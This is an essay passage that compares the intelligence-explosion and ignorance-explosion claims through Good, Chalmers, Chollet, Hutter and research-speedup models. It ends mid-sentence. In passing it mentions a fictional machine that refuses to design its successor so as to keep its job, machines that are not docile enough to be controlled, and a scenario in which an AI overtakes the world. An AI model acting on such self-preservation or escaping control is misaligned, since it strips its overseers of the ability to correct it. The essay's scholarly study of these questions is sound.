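# Intelligence Explosion and Ignorance Explosion: Do They Describe Real Dynamics?

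## The two claims and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in what machines can do, caused by machines improving the design of machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. An ignorance explosion is a rapid rise in ignorance, caused by the growth of knowledge and technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the philosopher Phil Torres each described some form of it, and none of their accounts depends on machines that design better machines.

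### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this argument relies on repetition. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor.

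In recursive self-improvement, as researchers call this loop, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the loop can run through a whole research operation, with AI agents, people, automated tests and computers all taking part. Despite the word "self", it doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. The loop is recursive because the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: AI systems write better code and designs for their successors, they produce better data to train them on, or many of them divide up the work and specialise.

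The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. This broad usage helps separate the process from its result, since recursive self-improvement could go on for years without causing an explosion.

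Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that performs about as well as a skilled person on most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at all intellectual tasks. Good's early term for it was "ultraintelligent machine". Neither level has a precise threshold. Ord mentions that the computer scientist François Chollet dissents, defining intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that definition, a system could match people on every test of skill and still be less intelligent if it needed vastly more training to do so.

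Good's explosion starts with a machine that already beats people at everything. The loop could start much earlier, because it strictly needs only skill at AI research and development, which means designing, training and testing AI systems. A machine might become extraordinary at that work while remaining mediocre at other things. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by modeling "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately.

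### The ignorance explosion

In *Will cognitive enhancement technology make us dumber?*, Torres (2010) describes both an individual and a collective version of the ignorance explosion.

The individual version concerns relative ignorance, a phrase of Winner's that *Towards a Theory of Ignorance* (2009) quotes:

relative ignorance = what humanity as a whole knows − what one person knows

*When Technology Ceases to Amaze*, in The New Atlantis, imagines somebody in the 1950s holding an iPhone and asks how many of today's owners understand the workings of their gadgets any better than that person would. Humanity knows how to make the phone because thousands of specialists each know part of the process, but an owner may know only how to use it. A person's relative ignorance can grow even while they learn more. If humanity went from 1,000 known facts to 10,000 while one well-read person went from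 100 to 200, that person's knowledge would double, but their relative ignorance would rise from 900 facts to 9,800. Lukasiewicz's (1994) chapter "The ignorance explosion" covers human intellectual capacity, the growth of science and, according to its contents list, "the vanishing grasp".

The collective version leaves the individual out. It compares the questions that humanity has asked with the answers that humanity has found:

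open questions = questions asked − questions answered

Kelly, in *The Expansion of Ignorance*, an essay on the blog The Technium, claims that "every answer breeds at least two new questions", so the number of open questions grows as science succeeds. Kelly gives microscopes and telescopes as examples of tools that do this. Someone who looks at a drop of pond water under a microscope learns that it contains living things, and then wants to know what they are, what they eat, and whether the water is safe to drink. Only questions that somebody has asked are counted, so by this measure people in the Stone Age were not ignorant of subatomic particles.

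### Three different quantities

Good's claim is about how capable machines are. The two versions of the ignorance explosion are about gaps, one between what humanity knows and what one person understands, the other between the questions humanity has asked and those it has answered. Machine ability can change independently of either gap, so evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other.

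Both claims could be true. Machines might design better machines that make discoveries at great speed, so that each person grasps a smaller share of what is known while the list of open questions grows. Both would be false if machine progress ran into diminishing returns, and better teaching and theories let people keep up with what is known and answer questions faster than new ones arose. Kelly's argument doesn't depend on AI, because ordinary human science would be enough to lengthen the list. Torres speculates that people with technologically enhanced minds might one day know everything humanity knows, in which case a great rise in intelligence would reduce relative ignorance to zero.

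### What counts as an explosion

"Explosion" is a metaphor, and we can test it only once we specify which of four shapes of growth it means. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date.

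Each quantity in the table below starts at 100. The linear row gains 10 a month, and the exponential row gains 10% a month. The super-exponential row extends an example of Ord's and grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. The singular row follows the formula 1,000 ÷ (10 − months elapsed).

| Growth | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
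| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 214 | 236 | 259 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 360 | 1,764 | 3,352 | 6,704 |
| Singular | 100 | 111 | 125 | 143 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | infinite |

After one month the rows are almost identical. The singular row is lower than the row above it at every reading from month 2 to month 9, then passes every finite number during the tenth month. A rising percentage growth rate is therefore no sign that a singularity is coming. Ord makes this point against a common family of economic models, in which all super-exponential growth is singular only because of the equation the modellers chose.

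Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the singular case, where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That definition is clear but demanding, and Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field expects it to come literally true. Researchers who use singular models mostly expect them to fit for a while and then break down as some limit takes hold. A more useful test is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems alone are enough to make AI progress speed up, with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. If progress speeds up only because companies hire more people and buy more chips, Good's mechanism isn't driving it.

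The speed of progress is separate from the shape of its curve. Ord describes a case in which AI makes research ten times faster, with no further speedup. Society would get a decade of progress every year, but the curve would keep its old shape, compressed in time. This would not be an explosion by any of the definitions above, but it might be just as hard to live through.

The ignorance explosion is a weaker claim about the shape of growth than the intelligence explosion. Kelly holds that the gap between questions and answers grows exponentially. Torres reasons that humanity's knowledge grows exponentially "or something close to that" while each person's mental resources stay fixed, so relative ignorance would grow at about the same rate as knowledge. Both claims belong in the second row of the table, while the modern form of the intelligence explosion belongs in the third or fourth.

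### AI in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in a later OpenAI study, agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed three quarters of the hardest coding tasks on the software that runs AI models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the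 nonprofit evaluator METR, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress at the AI company Anthropic ran about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relays the assessors' view that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

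### What would settle the matter

A doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that Good was right. His claim depends first on a feedback loop in which each improvement helps to produce the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a rise in the share of research done by AI does not demonstrate such a loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that even a system that has become better at improving AI over a few generations may not keep accelerating, since that requires the gains to compound.

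If there is a loop, what follows depends on its strength. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort (which also includes computing power for experiments), and more effort yields a more capable model. Weakness at any stage weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be strengthening. Two months later, with access to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson judged an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thought that it "still could go either way".

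We also can't infer from the loop's strength today where it will stop. Experiments need chips, training needs data, and some research may continue to need people. Ord adds that each cycle takes time, and that this time probably can't shrink to zero.

The same questions apply to the ignorance explosion, but the answers differ between its two versions. Relative ignorance grows whenever humanity's knowledge grows faster than one person's, whatever the cause, so it needs no feedback loop. The question is then whether tools and teaching can increase how much one person grasps. Kelly's version involves a loop, because answers raise new questions, which prompt research that finds more answers. The loop's strength is the number of new questions each answer raises, and the loop would have a limit if the number of possible questions were finite.

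All of these claims face a measurement problem. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. No fact about chess settles which scale is right. The claim that machine intelligence grows super-exponentially has the same weakness, since a change of scale can make the acceleration disappear. Singular growth would remain singular on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Ignorance is even harder to quantify. Kelly uses patents and scientific articles as a rough measure of knowledge but offers no count of questions.

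## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Good's whole argument takes up three sentences of the 1965 paper. With the steps numbered, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. So it could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better machines in turn, and so on.
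4. So if anybody builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good never states step 3, and step 2 needs further argument, because a machine that surpasses people at design may not be able to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) provides that argument in *The Singularity*. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it can design something better than the best machine people can design, it can design something better than itself. The argument fails if the machine beats people only by reaching the same designs faster or more cheaply.

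### The proviso and the forecast

Good then calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often cut this condition. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, as do the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it. A Gizmodo article says that people also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good plainly thought that humanity needed the machine and also had reason to fear it. He suggests valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but warns that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

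Good adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. This limits his claim that people could then stop inventing things, because they would still have to invent a way to control a machine that wouldn't help. It doesn't weaken the argument for an explosion, since a disobedient machine could design successors just as well as a docile one. The proviso is also an odd safeguard, because the explanation is useful only if the machine is already fairly cooperative.

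Good also made a forecast: it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine. (Good's guess about the design has aged better. The paper expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reinforcement, which is a fair description of today's leading models, although the tiny radio transmitters that Good thought might connect the neurons have not caught on.)

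The missed dates don't refute the argument, because the argument is conditional. If an engineer says that a dam will probably fail by March, and that the valley will flood when it does, a dam still standing in April counts against only the first claim. But the missed dates do give some reason to doubt the argument. Good thought that going from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one might only double the cost, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine within decades. Chalmers says that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failed predictions should make us revise our beliefs. If people badly underestimated how hard it is to design intelligence, it might also be harder for machines than Good supposed.

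### From one better machine to a long sequence

Good passes from "could design even better machines" to an explosion within a single sentence. Chalmers splits the passage into three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

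Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion true by definition.

The argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should eventually manage it too. The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI is made. Chalmers observes that human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but can't easily be improved to produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different, because researchers can usually improve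 the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Good made a similar argument in 1962, when he suggested that going from a machine with a baby's latent intelligence to one with the baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to the cost.

Good's own argument supports the third premise. Suppose an AI system is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio. If it can create a successor that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same ratio, and each successor can do the same, intelligence will eventually pass any given level. For this to happen, each system must actually build what it is capable of building, and each gain in intelligence must bring a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

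A machine might not want to build its successor. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. That reply doesn't cover cases where people forbid the work or the machine has no wish to change. Chalmers regards missing or contrary motivation as the most likely reason that machines able to build better ones would not do so. Motivation would be no obstacle if the first system to surpass people greatly valued creating better ones, but if such a system arrived later, others might already be able to stop it.

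Chalmers calls the requirement about design ability the proportionality thesis. It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the whole argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table below compares this case with steady 10% gains, and with gains of 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). Intelligence starts at 100 in each row.

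| Gain in each generation | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10% | 100 | 110.0 | 121.0 | 133.1 | 161.1 | 259.4 | 11,739 |
| 10%, then half the previous gain | 100 | 110.0 | 115.5 | 118.4 | 120.6 | 121.3 | 121.4 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 100 | 110.0 | 115.5 | 119.4 | 124.8 | 133.0 | 155.6 |

With steady gains, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, every machine is better than the one that designed it, but intelligence never exceeds about 121.4. Steps 1 to 3 of Good's argument can therefore all be true while the conclusion is false. In the last row, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes roughly 620 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to rise a hundredfold. That is too slow to count as an explosion, so showing that the gains never run out is not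 enough to establish one.

Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting the gains to hold up. First, a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. Second, a relatively small difference in design ability among people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the first reason just restates the thesis, and that the second draws on only a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

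I find Thorstad's first objection decisive against the Turing example, since one data point can't show that a relationship holds over dozens of generations.

The objection about design ability is easier to avoid. Chalmers had already shown that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence", as long as some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and is linked to the other abilities we care about, such as doing science. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability of their own. That was true, but AI systems now do part of the work of designing their successors, so researchers can look for the proportionality in measurements.

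### When the explosion starts, and how far it goes

Neither Good nor Chalmers says exactly when an explosion would begin. Loosemore and Goertzel say the one absolute prerequisite is that an AI can understand its own design. Ordinary human-level ability might not be enough, because an AI that made a competent household servant could still be useless in a laboratory, as many people would be. In their account, the speed of human thought sets the pace until a better-qualified system arrives, and there is only "growth as usual". The explosion starts when a sufficiently capable AI begins work at an AGI research laboratory.

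This test is helpful because it is about a job rather than intelligence in general. But it assumes that such machines arrive at a fairly definite moment, and their real arrival has been gradual. OpenAI's automated research intern, which still needs human direction, can do more than the household servant but less than Loosemore and Goertzel require. Their system must compete with the best human minds and think imaginatively about improving the design of intelligent systems.

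They count the process as an explosion only if it takes AI from human level to roughly 100 or 1,000 times human level, meaning, loosely, that it makes discoveries and inventions at 100 or 1,000 times the human rate. At the upper end, an AI scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They admit that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, but they don't think the argument needs one.

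Loosemore and Goertzel would call a climb to 1,000 times human level "an explosion of sorts" even if it took a century, because machines would be creating more powerful machines and the world would be different ever after. But a thousandfold rise in a century is growth of only about 7% a year, with a doubling every ten years. It could be exponential growth at a constant rate. Good's 1962 essay defined "explosive" more strictly, as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. A century-long climb might transform the world and still not meet that definition, so anyone who argues that an explosion is probable needs to say which kind they mean. Loosemore and Goertzel argue for their kind mainly by answering a list of possible limiting factors, from slow experiments to hardware shortages.

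### Would intelligence explode, or only speed?

Chalmers separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A machine that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster is not obviously more intelligent. He says either explosion could happen without the other, although they would work well together. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, and designing a successor always takes two years of the machine's own time. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. On paper, both speed and intelligence become infinite by then. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

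The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, largely agrees with Chalmers but asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. For a while, people outside can record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually they can't keep up. Since perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, they may not recognise what they see as intelligent. Hutter asks: "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?"

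The puzzle depends on speeding up the surroundings along with the thinkers. In an AI laboratory, faster chips would speed up the AI researchers but not the people, the chip factories or the physical experiments. Hutter also considers this case. He says that an agent that speeds up relative to its environment has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much it can learn from limited information by thinking longer. Loosemore and Goertzel count this as a gain in intelligence, because human-level thought would be more effective at a thousand times the speed. People could also notice an explosion without understanding it. Hutter expects them to see huge amounts of matter turned into computers and, if the machines keep expanding, to compete with them for resources.

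A more serious difficulty is that intelligence may have a maximum. In a world of only tic-tac-toe games, a player with a perfect strategy could not become more intelligent, however fast its computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play would take an impractical amount of computing, so programs can approach perfection without reaching it. For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and gives every agent a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

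An infinite explosion is impossible on that scale, but changing the scale can make one appear. If a chess program's score I rises steadily towards 1, the quantity 1 ÷ (1 − I) grows without limit, from 10 at a score of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and on towards infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a player that gets slightly better has not become infinitely more intelligent.

A maximum would matter only if people were already close to it. Hutter doubts that we are but can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the top, and Good in 1962 thought it "odds on" that machines faced no such ceiling. The possibility of a maximum is therefore a strong objection to Chalmers's infinite sequence but a weak one to Loosemore and Goertzel's range of 100 to 1,000 times human level. Hutter is more sceptical about an intelligence explosion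 without new hardware, which "seems implausible" to him even if the algorithms improve, because a fixed amount of computing power limits how intelligent each agent can be. This shows that there is a limit but not how far away it is.

### A proof that a machine can't design its superior

Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) challenges step 2 of Good's argument by proving that, under certain assumptions, a machine that designs another machine must be the more intelligent of the two.

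The proof concerns idealised agents that sit in isolation forever, listing everything they know. Alexander scores them with ordinals, which extend counting past the infinite. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω × 2 and ω². Alexander uses computer programs to stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, one that prints that program stands for 1, and in general a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end therefore stands for ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program.

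Now suppose that agent A designs agent B:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program that lists every ordinal program B will ever recognise.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything on the list really is an ordinal program.
3. The listing program therefore stands for an ordinal greater than every ordinal on B's list, and A knows this.
4. So A's score is higher than B's.

A second result, which does not depend on using ordinals to measure intelligence, is that there can be no infinite sequence of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out", is at least "not a foregone conclusion".

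Alexander also points out that the theorem wouldn't apply if two machines designed a third together, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. Neither would know all of the code, so the third machine could be more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, the principle that no line of organisms can continue forever by asexual reproduction alone.

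The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on real machines. The theorem's weakest assumption is that a designer knows its successor will never believe a mathematical falsehood. Nobody knows that about any large AI model today. The theorem doesn't apply to a designer that merely hopes or expects its successor to be reliable, even without secret collaboration.

The measure is also a poor guide to what a machine can do in a limited time. AlphaGo Zero's programmers knew its code, yet in three days it taught itself to play Go far better than any human. Alexander's agents have unlimited time, and with that the programmers could have worked through the code by hand and found the same moves. The result about infinite sequences is no great obstacle either, because it allows any finite number of generations, and a hundredfold rise at 10% a generation takes 49.

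### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) objects to treating intelligence as a property of a single brain or machine. According to the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, intelligence is "situational": a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and the environment is what currently holds us back. If so, a better brain alone would achieve much less than Good supposed. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's evidence that, of the billions of human brains that have come and gone, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

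The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no single brain has designed an airliner either. Good's argument needs only a person, or a large group working with computers, to build the first machine. After that, the machines can also work in groups. Chollet's point does count against the idea of a lone program becoming superintelligent in isolation, but a loop that runs through a whole research organisation already includes much of the wider system Chollet has in mind.

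Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) One of Chollet's arguments is that general intelligence doesn't exist, because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world isn't a random sample of all possible problems. It has patterns, and some methods can pick up more of them than others. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads is right about one kind of coin. A simple learning rule estimates the chance of heads as

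(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

and adapts to a coin with any bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two thirds. A person can do better still by spotting that the coin alternates between heads and tails, a pattern that the rule misses. Generality comes in degrees, then, and nothing in the theorem says that people have reached the highest degree available.

Chollet also argues that human intelligence is specialised for being human. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that people have learned to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them to do, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot. The case of the children tells us little about what an engineer could build, because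 human babies have always had other people around and evolution had no reason to produce brains that could manage without them. A machine can also acquire culture. The original AlphaGo started from a large store of human games, and today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation, a machine that has absorbed much of the written record already has a good part of it.

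In the AI Podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Chollet's example is science, which has been improving its own tools for centuries without, on this view, speeding up exponentially. This is a better argument than the one about billions of brains, since it would apply to a research organisation as much as to a lone machine.

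The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts part of this argument. Barak agrees that intelligence alone rarely lets a person change the course of history, and cites William James Sidis, a prodigy whose gifts led to little. But Barak thinks science has been accelerating, because its results help produce further ones. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computers help physicists do physics. Barak adds that a simulated population of merely average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Chollet and Barak therefore disagree about whether science has sped up, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures scientific progress. Barak expects progress to keep accelerating as people use their tools to build better ones. This forecast doesn't involve an ultraintelligent machine, and the process it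 describes has no obvious starting date.

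## The advantages machines have over human researchers

Good's argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses people. If AI reaches human level first, the argument needs a reason why progress wouldn't stall there. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), then at the institute now called MIRI, gave several in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The chapter defends three claims:

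1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Their list of machine advantages supports the second claim. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn everything from scratch. A program that reasoned as well as a person would have none of these limits, so it would already be ahead of people in other respects.

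### What each advantage adds to research

The simplest advantage is more hardware. A computer can fill a warehouse, and a laboratory can use the extra capacity to run a larger model, let a model think for longer, or run more models at once. Some readers who commented on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import'* objected that this isn't a gain in intelligence, because the chapter defined intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used. The objection matters little for the speed of research. As one reader replied, machines could turn extra hardware directly into extra thought, whereas a person who buys a second computer still has one brain.

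Machines also send signals faster than brains do, at a large fraction of the speed of light rather than 75 metres per second or less. A reader pointed out that this has been true of most computers, including slow ones, so signal speed isn't what makes a computer fast. The chapter's better point is that software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware. A laboratory can't get this advantage by hiring, because ten people can't finish one line of thought in a tenth of the time.

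Copying removes the need to train each new researcher. The first capable AI may take decades of work, but copying its file produces another with everything the first has learned. If one AI becomes 10% better at its job, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it. But copies share blind spots. One reader suggested that a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics, because every one of them would expect it to lead nowhere.

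The ability to edit its own code could make an AI a better researcher, and this is the advantage closest to Good's loop. Human researchers can't make precise, repeatable changes to a brain to see whether they help. A reader of the draft added that an AI could save snapshots of itself, then run slightly different versions from the same starting point on the same problem, which is a more controlled experiment than psychologists can run on people.

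The economist Robin Hanson doubts that editing would achieve so much so fast. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson on a scenario in which a small team's AI discovers a powerful new architecture, keeps it secret and overtakes the rest of the world within days to months, which Hanson likens to a comic-book super-villain's plot. Among fifteen objections, Hanson argues that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research and that new proposals for it were increasingly rare. A year later Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which counts against both points. But Google published it and its rivals adopted it, which supports Hanson's doubt that one team could keep a decisive discovery to itself. None of this rules out a speedup across a whole industry.

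Finally, copies with the same goals should coordinate more easily than people, who compete for credit and promotion. Muehlhauser and Salamon call such a group a "copy clan". But the copies would still need a way to divide up the work. A reader imagined giving each copy one page of search results and telling it to follow the interesting references. The references would overlap, and copies with identical interests would duplicate even more work than human colleagues do.

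### A thousand times the labour

Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 researchers gains 100,000 copies of an AI that is as good as its average researcher and thinks ten times as fast. In one year the copies contribute

100,000 copies × 10 years of thinking each = 1,000,000 researcher-years

and the people contribute another 1,000. The laboratory's labour has risen about a thousandfold.

If machines multiplied the amount of research being done, progress would rise by much less. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is mostly worthless.

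A common way to allow for this is to raise the growth in the number of researchers to a power below 1, here called λ. Speed can count in full for the moment, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate their own work:

speedup = (growth in number of researchers)^λ × speed of thought

The number of researchers has grown about a hundredfold. If λ is 0.7, that growth contributes a factor of 25, and the whole speedup is about 250. If λ is 0.3, it contributes only a factor of 4, and the speedup is 40. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses a λ of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The lower value suits this laboratory better.

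Even 40 is too high if the experiments don't speed up as well. A project with five weeks of thinking and five weeks of waiting for results would still take five and a half weeks if the thinking went ten times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the overall effect by imagining three companies with the same total computing power. A normal company has 4,000 staff and a year to work. A slow one has 800 staff, none of them better than today's median researcher, and only a week. An automated one has 200,000 world-class staff and 50 years, to represent AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. They guess the normal company would make progress at least ten times as fast as the slow one. If so, the automated company should be faster than the normal one by a similar factor, and their best guess is about 20.

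The automated company has 2,500 times the labour of the normal one, so its speedup is much smaller than its increase in labour. Applying the same relationship between labour and speedup to the laboratory of 1,000 gives a speedup of about 14.

| How labour turns into progress | Speedup from 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- |
| In full | 1,000 |
| λ = 0.7, speed counted in full | 250 |
| λ = 0.3, speed counted in full | 40 |
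| Scaled from Greenblatt and Lifland's guess, with fixed computing power | 14 |

The last row is a rough extrapolation from a guess, and it could be too high. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the copies think differently enough from one another, which sets aside the problem of the billion Einsteins. They also assume that adding labour helps about as much as removing it would hurt. That would be false of water on a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that AI researchers' computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so today's balance between labour and computing power is unlikely to be a special one. But the number of researchers grew over those years too, so we can't infer from that record what happens when labour multiplies and computing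 power stays fixed.

The formula may also overstate the benefit of adding researchers. With λ at 0.3, every doubling of their number speeds up progress by 23%, however many there are already. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) explains that standard growth models share this assumption, and that Trammell's report challenges it. If there is a limit to how finely a laboratory can divide its work and combine the results, the last 50,000 copies might add almost nothing.

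Still, a 14-fold speedup would fit 14 years of progress into one, at least until discoveries became harder to find.

### How fast research effort would grow

The number of copies wouldn't stay at 100,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast total AI research effort would grow once it equalled that of all human researchers. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. Their estimate has two inputs:

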